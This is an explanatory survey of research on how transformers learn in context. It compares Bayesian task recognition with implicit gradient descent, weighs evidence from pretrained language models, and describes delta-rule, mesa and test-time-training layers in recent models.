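The ideal way to do it is Bayesian inference. Suppose training contained only two tasks, y = x and y = 3x, equally often, with noise of variance 1 in the labels. Before any examples, each task has probability ½. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, give the rule for updating such probabilities, which is to weight each stored task by

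exp(−(sum of its squared errors) / 2σ²)

with σ² the variance of the noise. If the first example is (1, 1.5), the errors of the two tasks are 0.5 and 1.5 in size. The weights are about 0.88 and 0.32, so the first task now has a probability of 73%, and the best slope to predict with is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 3, or about 1.5. After a second example, (2, 2.5), the first task has a probability of 99.9%. The predictions have improved quickly, and nothing in the process resembles fitting a line.

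The two accounts are less opposed than they sound. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, is also Bayesian inference, but with a bell-shaped prior that allows every possible slope. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their own networks' algorithm as inference of this kind. A network can give Bayesian answers and use gradient descent to compute them. The disagreement is over whether the prior contains only the tasks from training or extends to others.

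Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on regression tasks with eight coefficients and up to 16 noisy examples, all drawn from a fixed, limited set of tasks. With up to about 64 tasks in the set, the network performed like the Bayesian recognizer, very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. Training on more data from the same tasks made the network more like the recognizer if the set was smaller than a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression, even on new tasks, if it was larger.

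This is surprising because the transformer was trained to minimize error on the training tasks, and the recognizer has lower error on them. Above the threshold, the transformer was somewhat less accurate on those tasks and could solve new ones as a result. Poor memory of the training tasks does not fully explain this. Raventós and colleagues blurred the recognizer's stored tasks by the amount that helped it most, and the transformer still did better on new tasks. The threshold also grew only roughly linearly with the number of coefficients, while the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.

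### Both mechanisms in one kind of network

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found that the two strategies use separate circuits. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. When training included fewer than about 94 chains, the network averaged information about neighboring states into a single vector that identified the chain, then used this vector to look up stored probabilities. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from a different chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed that other chain's probabilities.

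With more chains, the network found earlier occurrences of the current state and averaged what had come next. This general circuit works on any chain, including new ones. It learns from the context, but by counting, not by repeatedly correcting errors. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the general circuit appeared first and the recognition circuit eventually replaced it.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this order as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They treat a network's prediction as a weighted average of a recognizer's and a generalizer's. After N training steps, the log odds in favor of the recognizer are

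γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

Here ΔL is how much more accurate the recognizer is on the training tasks. ΔC is a penalty for its greater complexity, since it has to store every task, and a fitted exponent β controls how fast the penalty grows. Early in training the penalty is larger than the first term, so the network generalizes. Later the first term may overtake the penalty, and the network loses some of its ability to learn new tasks. With more training tasks, the penalty is larger and the first term takes longer to overtake it.

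With only α, β and γ to fit, this formula predicted the outputs of regression transformers throughout training with an average R² of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. It also gives reason to doubt that the threshold is permanent. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks to estimate the mix of balls in an urn and saw them shift slowly toward recognition even with many tasks, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had claimed. But Wurgaft and colleagues also think the shift might never happen when there are so many tasks that the two strategies give nearly the same answers.

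*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes networks in which in-context learning fades with long training. The networks end up with a hybrid strategy that combines the context with knowledge stored in the weights, rather than relying on recognition alone.

### A task unlike any in training

The accounts differ most on a task absent from training. For example, the recognizer that has stored y = x and y = 3x might receive noiseless examples of y = 5x. The table compares its estimated slope with that of ridge regression, using a penalty that corresponds to a prior on the slope with mean 0 and variance 1.

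| Examples in the context | Slope from recognition | Slope from ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 |
| (1, 5) | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| (1, 5), (2, 10) | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| (1, 5), (2, 10), (3, 15) | 3.0 | 4.7 |

On a task unlike those in training, a recognizer assigns high confidence to the wrong answer, and more examples don't help because the context can only select or blend what is already in its weights. Regression approaches the new task's slope even if that slope never occurred in training. An optimizer can also fail on new tasks, for instance when its step size is wrong for them, so failure alone does not show which mechanism a network uses. Success well outside the training tasks is more informative.

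The new tasks in Raventós and colleagues' study came from the same bell-shaped distribution as the old ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Each of their tasks was a set of ten coefficients, which can be pictured as an arrow of length one in ten dimensions. They trained only on arrows within a certain angle of a fixed direction and tested on arrows in all other directions. An ideal Bayesian whose prior covers only the training region can do no better than choose the arrow in that region nearest the true one.

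Networks trained on angles up to about 120° learned new tasks inside the training region but did badly outside it. Networks trained on wider ranges did well in every direction, including almost directly opposite the center of the training region, where they performed much like ordinary least squares. The threshold was about the same for networks with two, three and ten layers. The more specialized networks beat least squares inside their region when they had only a few examples. The number of training tasks also mattered, since networks trained on a few widely scattered tasks could not learn new ones even from the same region.

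This is good evidence that a context can produce a fitted model that training never contained. Whether it does depends on what is new about the task. Goddard and colleagues cite other studies in which transformers failed on inputs from a new distribution, on coefficients at right angles to all the trained ones, or on a new type of relationship between input and label. They suspect that more varied training data would have helped with the first. In their own successful tests, which also included classification and a small nonlinear model, the new tasks always had the same form as the trained ones. The context supplied new coefficients, while the kind of function to fit and the error to reduce came from training.

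## Whether pretrained language models learn by gradient descent in context

Researchers trained the small transformers described so far on regression or sequence prediction and then tested them on the same kind of problem. A language model trains on ordinary text instead, yet it too improves when a prompt contains examples. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the boldest claim about why. They argued that a pretrained model in effect fine-tunes itself on the examples in its prompt. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on examples of one task.)

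### Attention as a "meta-gradient"

Their argument starts from the equivalence behind the linear-attention proof. Training a linear layer by gradient descent changes its output in the same way as adding linear attention over the training examples, with the errors as values and the inputs as keys. Dai and colleagues ran this equivalence backwards. They took the attention in a language model, dropped the softmax step and a scaling factor, and separated the contribution of the examples from that of the remaining text. If q is the query, and k(i) and v(i) are the keys and values of the example tokens, the output is

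W₀ q + Σ v(i) (k(i)·q) = (W₀ + Σ v(i) k(i)ᵀ) q

where W₀ stands for what the layer would do without the examples. The examples act like a change to a weight matrix. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients".

The algebra is correct without softmax, but it holds for every linear attention layer, whatever its weights and whatever the text. Suppose the keys are 1 and 2 and the query is 3. With values of 2 and 4, the output is 2×3 + 4×6 = 30, which is the query multiplied by a weight of 10. With values of 7 and −1, the output is 15, which is the query multiplied by a weight of 5. If we call the values labels, the layer always takes a gradient step toward fitting them. This description is informative for the construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* because the values there contain the prediction errors on the task. Here the values are whatever the value matrix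 produces, so a network with random weights performs "meta-gradient" updates too.

The claim therefore depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets, most of them about sentiment. They compared putting up to 32 labeled examples in the prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same examples. To make the comparison fair, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, used each example once, and kept the order and format of the prompt. They then list four properties that the two procedures share. Three of these (the same training information, the same order, an effect only on keys and values) follow from how they set up the fine-tuning. The fourth, that both perform gradient descent, is the claim in question.

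Their measurements are more informative. With examples in the prompt, the models correctly answered more than 85% of the test items that fine-tuning had corrected. The examples also changed attention outputs in somewhat the same direction as fine-tuning did. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, compared with almost exactly 0 for random changes.

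Neither number is strong evidence. The 85% covers only items that fine-tuning corrected, so any sufficiently accurate method would score well on it. The two methods also differed widely in accuracy. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt. Random noise is too weak a baseline for the cosine similarity, because two changes that both help with a task probably have something in common, however they come about.

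Dai and colleagues also redesigned attention by analogy with momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent, and raised average accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7% across six datasets. But their change gives recent tokens more influence, as they point out, and that could explain the gain even if the model doesn't learn by gradient descent in context.

### The same scores without any training

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter baseline, the same network before training. An untrained transformer cannot learn in context, so if it still appears to resemble its fine-tuned version, the resemblance comes from the architecture.

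On five datasets, they compared the trained 1.3-billion-parameter model with a fully untrained one and with one that kept only its trained embeddings and normalization layers. For attention outputs, the untrained networks scored slightly higher overall. On SST-2, for example, the trained model's similarity was 0.05 and the fully untrained one's was 0.09. On a second measure, which compares changes in where the network attends, the trained model scored higher on three of the five datasets, once by a wide margin (0.31 against 0.05). Training therefore adds some resemblance to fine-tuning, but much less than the comparison with noise had suggested.

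Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in the original measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to length one before subtracting, so part of the model's original output remained in both changes and made them look alike. Deutch and colleagues show that two unrelated random changes of a suitable size would have a similarity of 0.25 under this measure. Without the rescaling, the average similarity for the trained model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

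Fine-tuning also differs structurally from in-context learning. When a transformer processes a prompt, the computation at layer 5 can depend only on layers 1 to 4. In fine-tuning, the gradient for layer 5 also depends on every later layer, because it measures how the final output would change. A single forward pass cannot send that information back to layer 5. Deutch and colleagues designed a variant of gradient descent that avoids this problem by predicting the next token from each layer separately and updating the layer using the error in that prediction. The variant resembled in-context learning more closely than ordinary fine-tuning did, with average similarities of 0.17 for attention outputs and 0.34 for attention patterns, up from 0.10 and 0.27. These similarities are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out incidental causes for the increase, such as the variant's much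 larger updates.

Their most useful observation may be that "gradient descent" is used in two senses. In the proofs and toy experiments, it means fitting a small model, such as a line, whose gradient is a simple sum. Dai and colleagues mean gradient descent on the transformer itself, with its billions of weights. Evidence for the first kind is therefore only weak support for the second, and evidence against the second mostly doesn't count against the first.

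### An exact weight change for any context

Dai and colleagues had to drop softmax to turn context into a weight change. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a way to keep it, by looking at the feed-forward network that follows attention in each transformer block. Let W be the first weight matrix of that network. Let a be the attention output at some token when part of the context is missing, and a′ the output when it is present. Then the block does exactly the same thing with the shorter context if one replaces W with W + ΔW, where

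ΔW = W (a′ − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying W + ΔW by a confirms this, because aᵀa cancels ‖a‖² and leaves Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′. As an example with single numbers, suppose W is 2 and the missing text would have raised the attention output from 3 to 4.5. Then ΔW is 2 × 1.5 × 3/9 = 1, so the new weight is 3. The new weight times the old output (3 × 3) and the old weight times the new output (2 × 4.5) both equal 9.

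The matrix ΔW has rank one, which means it is the product of one column and one row. Many other matrices would also work, but this is the smallest, and it leaves W's effect unchanged on any vector at right angles to a. Real transformer blocks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and the formula for these blocks needs an extra vector. Dherin and colleagues extended the result to a stack of such blocks and checked it on a ten-layer transformer, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

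The model's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, and the network never computes ΔW, so this result doesn't prove that a prompt retrains the model. Dherin and colleagues are explicit that they mean an equivalence between the actual computation and one that never takes place. ΔW also depends on a, so it is different at every token, and no single new set of weights represents the model after learning. The researchers did find that one fixed change could approximate the separate ones fairly well, but only in a one-layer network trained on regression.

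They go on to write the effect of adding one context token after another as a series of gradient steps. The step from one token to the next reduces the loss

L(W) = trace(Δᵀ W)

where Δ is, up to the step size, the negative of the change that the new token makes. This sounds like optimization until one notices that the construction works for any sequence of changes at all. Suppose a weight goes from 2 to 5 and then to 1. The first move is a gradient step of size one on the loss −3W, and the second is a gradient step on 4W. Neither loss has a minimum, the second has nothing to do with the first, and one can write them down only after seeing where the weight went. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient form is an algebraic consequence of adding up changes. It holds for untrained weights and for prompts that contain no task, and the weight-change identity holds for recurrent networks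 too.

To claim that a model minimizes a loss, one must be able to specify the loss in advance, and it must stay the same from one example to the next and predict how the model would respond to different examples. Least squares meets these requirements in the regression networks. Dherin and colleagues recover least squares from their formula if they assume linear attention and choose suitable weights. In a trained regression transformer, they also found that the implied weight changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from real fine-tuning. They report no such comparison for a language model.

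### Weights, order and outputs in LLaMA

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) studied a language model, Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They argue that neither the constructions nor the experiments with networks trained on regression provide much evidence about weights learned from text.

They then compared LLaMA's weights with those of the linear-attention construction. At LLaMA's size, the construction needs more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, but LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the zeros depend on the choice of coordinates. If one rotates the coordinates of the tokens, keys and queries, the layer performs the same gradient step with almost no zeros in its matrices. The evidence from another language model, GPT-J, is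 harder to dismiss. Over a stretch of training, its ability to learn in context stayed roughly the same while its weights changed steadily. An explanation of that ability therefore has to cover many weight settings, not just the one that a construction gives.

Shen and colleagues' main argument is that the order of the examples affects a language model's output but cannot affect standard gradient descent, which averages over all the examples before it takes a step. When they gave LLaMA eight labeled news items in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. Deutch and colleagues reply that order does matter if one applies gradient descent to one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. But Shen and colleagues had also tested two such variants, and LLaMA was much more sensitive to order than either. They did not test von Oswald and colleagues' algorithm for networks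 that process their input from left to right, which also depends on order, so their results are stronger evidence against textbook gradient descent than against optimization in general.

In a third comparison, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on one to eight examples and compared its ten most probable tokens after fine-tuning with its ten most probable when the same examples were in its prompt. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the examples in different orders. There was also a gap between fine-tuning and prompting when they fine-tuned only one layer's value matrix, a guess at where an inner model might be. One reason for caution is that fine-tuned versions of the model mostly had little overlap with each other either. Another is that all of this fine-tuning reduced LLaMA's error in predicting the label tokens, while an inner process might reduce a different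 error, on quantities nobody has identified.

After fine-tuning on eight examples, LLaMA classified 42% of the news items correctly, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. It reached about the same accuracy with only a few examples in its prompt. Eight examples contain too little information to teach a model what business news is, so LLaMA must have learned that earlier, and the examples specified how to apply it.

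### Known tasks and new ones

The prompts in the two kinds of research differ in a basic way. A regression prompt contains the whole problem. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) determine the slope, and nothing the network learned earlier about these particular numbers would help. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) uses the example prompt "France → Paris, Spain → Madrid, Japan →". Fitting to the first two pairs can't produce "Tokyo". The answer is in the model's weights, and the pairs show that the user wants capitals rather than currencies or the next country in a list. To describe this as gradient descent, one would have to specify what the model fits, what error it reduces, and in what space "Paris" is close to or far from the right answer, none of which Dai and colleagues' rewriting does.

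If prompts mostly identify tasks, incorrect examples should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* with six language models of up to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They usually put 16 examples in the prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. A regression fitted to random labels would be useless, but the language models' scores fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, on average 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and were still much better than with no examples. In several cases, even prompts whose labels were all wrong kept more than 90% of the benefit of correctly labeled examples.

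Other changes to the examples lowered accuracy more. It generally fell by 3 to 16 points when Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere. When they used random English words as labels, it fell by 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly. Examples without labels gave about the same accuracy as no examples, or lower. So the examples helped by showing the kind of text, the possible answers and the format. Accuracy also hardly improved beyond eight examples, though it should have kept improving if the models were learning the task itself.

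One of the six models, MetaICL, had received extra training to learn from examples in context. Random labels lowered its score by at most 0.9 points, the smallest drop among the six. Such training produced a learning algorithm in the regression networks, but here it seems to have made the model rely even less on which label went with which text.

Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the relationship between inputs and labels. That conclusion is too strong for language models in general. There were exceptions to their average results, the largest being a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a set of financial news. They also used standard datasets on topics that are common in training data, where recognition works best. Dherin and colleagues cite later work in which larger models did start to learn from switched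 labels.

A better test needs a task that the model cannot have seen. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) creates such tasks by replacing a large part of the vocabulary. In one version of a prompt, each replaced word always gets the same replacement, so every "school" might become "apple". In the control version, the same words change, but each occurrence gets a different random replacement. Both versions look like nonsense, and the unchanged words help the model recognize the task equally in both. Only the first version follows a rule that the model could learn from the examples, so if the model does better on that version, the improvement must come from the context.

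The table shows this advantage in percentage points of accuracy, with 20 examples in the prompt. The tasks are judging sentiment in the first two datasets, choosing the best ending to a passage in the third, and identifying what a pronoun refers to in the fourth.

| Dataset and share of vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 50% | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
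| Amazon reviews, 60% | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag, 30% | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande, 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

All eight gains on sentiment were statistically significant. On the Amazon reviews, Llama's advantage grew from 4.7 points with 5 examples to 10.1 points with 50, as one would expect if it were learning. Min and colleagues had not seen such growth. But Llama with 70 billion parameters had no larger an advantage than Llama with 8 billion.

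These effects are small, and Fang and colleagues had made them more likely by choosing examples that contained the replaced words from the test item. The models also may not have deciphered anything. If "love" always becomes "today", then "today" will appear mostly in positive reviews, and a model can use that fact without working out what "today" stands for. That would still be learning from the context, but a model could do it by something as simple as counting which words go with which label.

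### Looking inside larger models

Researchers cannot determine from behavior alone which mechanism a model uses, so some have tried to trace it inside the model. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) intervened on the internal connections of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model while it did five few-shot tasks. They found that the lower layers build a representation of each example, drawing partly on the examples before it, and the higher layers combine these representations into information about the task. These two stages do not resemble a series of layers that each reduce the remaining error.

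Other work has found that the examples produce a "task vector", a set of activations that can be transplanted into a run without examples to make the model do the task on a new input. This fits task recognition well, since the vector could be a pointer to a skill in the weights. But it doesn't exclude learning, because the fitted coefficients of a regression are also a vector and could be transplanted in the same way.

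The best candidate for optimization in a real language model comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a grid, took a random walk from neighbor to neighbor, and gave Llama 3.1 8B the list of words the walk passed through. Llama had to continue the list with a word next to the last one on the grid. It could not have learned from its training that "apple" is next to "bird". As the list grew longer, Llama became good at the task, and its internal representations of the words rearranged themselves until a two-dimensional plot of them showed the grid.

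The same thing happened with words on a ring. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled order, the usual weekly circle remained the most prominent pattern, and the new ring from the context appeared in the next two dimensions.

Park and colleagues measured the rearrangement with a quantity called the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

where h(i) is the model's average representation of word i and the sum runs over pairs of neighbors on the grid. It is low when neighbors have similar representations. The energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. They proved that representations with minimal energy, leaving aside degenerate cases, would produce just the kind of plot they saw. They therefore proposed that the model runs an energy minimization internally, and they offered this as evidence for implicit optimization outside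 toy settings.

The researchers call the proposal a hypothesis, and the falling energy does not establish it. They calculated the energy from the true grid, which the model never sees. Its fall shows that the representations came to match the grid, but any process that learned the grid could have produced that match. The energy also fell as the context grew longer, whereas the optimization steps in the constructions happen from layer to layer, and even a method that only counts improves with more data.

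*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* later offered a simpler explanation of the result, a well-known mechanism in which attention heads find where the current word appeared earlier in the text and predict the word that came after it. In a random walk, any word that followed "apple" before is a neighbor of "apple", so this rule gives valid answers without any map of the grid. Disabling these heads made the model substantially worse at the task. Park and colleagues had rejected copying as an explanation because accuracy did not rise as it would if the model could recall a word perfectly after seeing it once or twice. But a real circuit may be less reliable than that, so their comparison does not rule out copying.

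*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) takes a more theoretical approach, deriving the same grid-like arrangement from a process of "double convergence". In part of this process, a layer's representations of the same word gather into a tight cluster.

Claim 2 says that deployed language models learn in context and that they do so by optimization. The grid experiment is good evidence that they learn, because Llama picked up relations between words that it could only have found in its context. This goes well beyond choosing among known tasks, and the cipher results agree on a smaller scale. For optimization, the grid experiment offers a suggestive curve. Induction heads can't explain everything that language models do with examples, since "Tokyo" doesn't appear earlier in the capitals prompt. But where induction heads are enough, as they seem to be on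 the grid, the model is doing roughly what Gibson and colleagues' small networks did with new Markov chains, which doesn't require an inner loss.

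## Language-model layers with an optimizer built in

Researchers have to infer gradient descent in an ordinary transformer from weights, probes or behavior, but engineers built the gradient step into some newer language models. These models replace most attention layers with layers that keep a small memory and correct it slightly for each token.

Standard attention stores a key and a value for every token so far, so its memory use grows with the context. To avoid this growth, the newer layers compress the history into a matrix of fixed size, whose entries researchers call fast weights. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) contrasts them with slow weights, the ordinary parameters that stay fixed while the model is in use. Despite their name, fast weights count as activations. They are reset for each new sequence, so whatever a model learns through them is in-context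 learning.

### The delta rule

Linear attention can already work this way. A layer can compute its weighted sum of values by adding each new pair to a matrix S and then multiplying S by the query:

S ← S + v kᵀ, output = S q

This rule is limited because it only adds to S. Suppose keys and values are single numbers, and the key 1 arrives first with the value 3 and later with the value 5. S is then 8, and a query of 1 returns 8, which is neither the old value nor the new one.

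The delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960, first checks what the memory already returns for the key. Ideally Sk would equal v, so a natural loss is half the squared error:

L(S) = ½ ‖Sk − v‖²

The gradient of this loss with respect to S is (Sk − v)kᵀ, and one gradient step of size β gives

S ← S − β (Sk − v) kᵀ

With a key of 1, a target value of 3 and a β of 0.5, an empty memory returns 0, the error is −3, and S becomes 1.5. Each repeat of the same pair halves the error, so the second step has an error of −1.5 and takes S to 2.25. If the value for this key then changes to 5, the next step takes S to 3.625, halfway from 2.25 to 5. With a β of 1, the new value would replace the old one immediately.

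When keys are vectors, the factor kᵀ limits the change to the direction of the current key, so a key at right angles to it still retrieves what it did before. Overlapping keys interfere with each other. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, simulated this by storing an old value and then a new one under noisy copies of the same key, with a β of 1, and scored the memory by its similarity to the new value minus its similarity to the old one. The score was 0.999 without noise and 0.738 when the noise was a little over half as long as the key. Purely additive storage scored almost exactly zero throughout.

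The rule differs in two ways from the gradient steps in the proofs about linear attention. First, those steps had a constant size set in the weights, whereas these layers compute the step size β from the current token, so they can store one token firmly and nearly ignore the next. Second, those steps fitted the inputs and labels of a task, whereas these layers fit keys and values that the slow weights compute from activations, and these keys and values can represent whatever proved useful in training. *ParaTTT* (2026) explains that ordinary training sends gradients back through the inner updates, which shapes the projections, gates and learning rates that define the inner problem. Engineers choose the form of the loss, but training and the context determine what the keys and values in it represent.

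### Delta-rule layers in released models

Gated DeltaNet adds forgetting to the delta rule. Before each correction, it multiplies the whole memory by a number between 0 and 1, which also depends on the current token. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a separate number for each dimension of the key. If D is the diagonal matrix of these numbers, the update is

S ← SD − β (SDk − v) kᵀ

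and *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that it reduces to Gated DeltaNet when all the numbers are equal.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters both use Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. In the smaller model, each Gated DeltaNet layer holds 32 memories of 128 by 128 numbers, about half a million numbers, however long the context. Each memory has room for at most 128 keys at right angles to each other, so in a context of many thousands of tokens the layer must constantly overwrite and discard stored information.

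Moonshot introduced KDA in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka describes it in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, came out in November and kept every KDA layer, but changed the other attention layers so that each query uses at most 2,048 selected positions.

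| Model | Delta-rule layers | Other attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 24 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 45 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 24 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 | 24 |

Other models of late 2026 also use these layers. Raschka lists KDA among the components of GLM-5.3-Flash. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three KDA layers for each full-attention layer. Its developers chose KDA after experiments in which it scored about 2 to 6 percentage points higher than Gated DeltaNet in mathematics. Alibaba's largest model, Qwen4-Max, combines Gated DeltaNet with an attention mechanism that skips irrelevant parts of the prompt (Deutscher, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*). Alibaba has not released Qwen4-Max's weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*), so outside researchers can't examine the model's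 memories. But on December 4 it released the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as having the latest Qwen architecture.

The second claim in the chain is that deployed language models learn by optimization in context. Part of this claim is true of these models by construction, since Kimi K3 takes a gradient step in each of 69 layers for every token it reads. It is less clear that such a model learns a new task from examples through these steps. Each step stores an association for later use, which is much simpler than learning a task, and the full-attention layers can attend to the examples directly.

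Engineers are not committed to gradient descent either. A later design, Gated DeltaNet-2, looks up the old value using a reweighted copy of the key but erases it along the original key. When the two directions differ, the update is no longer a plain gradient step on any loss. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed in *KDA+* that such a memory can keep growing even after the model stops writing to it. In their tests on sequences of 64,000 tokens, 3 of 8 pretraining runs failed. Another run finished normally even though an entry in its memory had reached about 3 × 10³⁶, so the growth was not visible in the training loss. Their own design realigns the lookup and erasure directions.

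### Solving the inner problem completely

At each token, the mesa-layer solves the whole least-squares problem again using every pair so far, whereas a delta-rule layer takes one step using only the latest pair. Von Oswald's group proposed the mesa-layer in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, but that version had to process tokens one at a time, which made training slow. *MESANET* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) made the layer practical to train.

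The layer finds the matrix Φ that minimizes

½ Σ ‖v(i) − Φ k(i)‖² + a penalty on large entries

with the sum running over all pairs so far and older pairs counting for less. This would seem to require keeping every pair, but two running sums are enough. G adds up the products v kᵀ, and H adds up the products k kᵀ. The output is

G (H + Λ)⁻¹ q

where Λ comes from the penalty. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) from the earlier proof and a query of 4, G is 10 and H is 5 without the penalty and the forgetting, so the output is the exact answer, 8. A delta-rule layer with a β of 0.1 would have reached a slope of only 0.92 and an output of 3.68. The mesa-layer performs the same calculation that the multi-layer proof for sequences spread over a stack of linear attention layers, but does it within a single layer.

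Inverting a matrix at every token would take a lot of computation, so the layer uses the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve linear equations by improving an approximate answer step by step. It can stop when the answer is accurate enough, so it does more computation on some contexts than on others. With k steps, it needs roughly k times as much computation as plain linear attention.

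MesaNet is a language model built from these layers. Von Oswald and colleagues trained versions with up to a billion parameters and compared them with models that differed only in this type of layer. They report that MesaNet had lower perplexity (less uncertainty about the next token) than DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and a standard transformer, but was worse than the transformer at recalling specific items from the context. All the models with fixed-size memories made most of their gains on early tokens, while the transformer did better on later ones. Still, MesaNet's advantage over DeltaNet suggests that solving the inner problem better can make a better language model, provided that the model trains with the better solver.

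### Test-time training layers

Instead of solving the problem more fully, one can make the memory more flexible. A test-time training layer replaces the matrix S with a small neural network f, whose own weights W are the fast weights. For each token, the layer takes a gradient step on

½ ‖f(k) − v‖²

and then outputs f(q), the updated network's response to the query. If f is linear, *ParaTTT* notes, this is exactly the delta rule.

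With a nonlinear f, each gradient depends on all the updates before it, so a computer can't calculate them in parallel. Implementations therefore process tokens in blocks and compute every gradient in a block from the weights at the start of the block. This can change what the layer computes. In the linear case, if the layer computed all its gradients from an initial memory of zero, every error would be −v, because the memory would hold nothing to correct. *DeltaTTT* (2026) shows that the result would be plain linear attention.

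The usual account is that these layers memorize. The inner loss measures how well the network reproduces the stored values, and a query retrieves one of them. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) describes the map from keys to values as learned in context rather than during training. On this account, a lower inner loss should mean a better memory and, all else equal, a better model.

### Layers that climb their own loss

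Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested that account in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* and found that it failed in several ways. They worked with two designs, LaCT and ViTTT. They used LaCT as a language model with 760 million parameters and as a smaller model that renders a scene from a new viewpoint, and they used ViTTT to classify images.

In the first test, trained models took more inner steps than they had during training. The inner loss generally fell, as one would expect, but the models did steadily worse at both language and rendering.

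They then reversed the inner update, so that each step increased the inner loss, and retrained the models from scratch. In a separate test, they kept the original update but read the memory with the key instead of the query, which should make a lookup fail.

| Version | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | Rendering, decibels (higher is better) | Image classification, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
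| Gradient descent | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Neither change did any real harm. Gradient ascent even gave slightly better results on two of the three tasks.

Liu and colleagues explain this by multiplying out the updates. If the last layer of the inner network is linear and has no bias term, the output always has the form

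(transformed query) × (initial memory + Σ transformed key × transformed value)

which is linear attention. The transformed value is the step size times the negative of the loss's derivative with respect to the inner network's output. The loss affects the sum through these transformed quantities, and the slow weights around the layer can adapt to them during training.

Both designs use a dot-product loss, −v f(k), rather than a squared error. For example, if f is a single number S, the key is 1, the value is 3 and the step size is 1, then descent adds 3 to the memory and ascent subtracts 3. Changing the sign of a later weight makes the output identical. The extra inner steps hurt for a related reason, because they change the attention operation that the rest of the model has learned to work with.

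If this explanation is right, much of the inner machinery should be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues removed it from the language model piece by piece. Updating only the last layer of the inner network improved perplexity to 15.93. Removing everything else, including momentum and the nonlinear network, left plain linear attention with a perplexity of 16.80, only about 0.4 worse than the full design.

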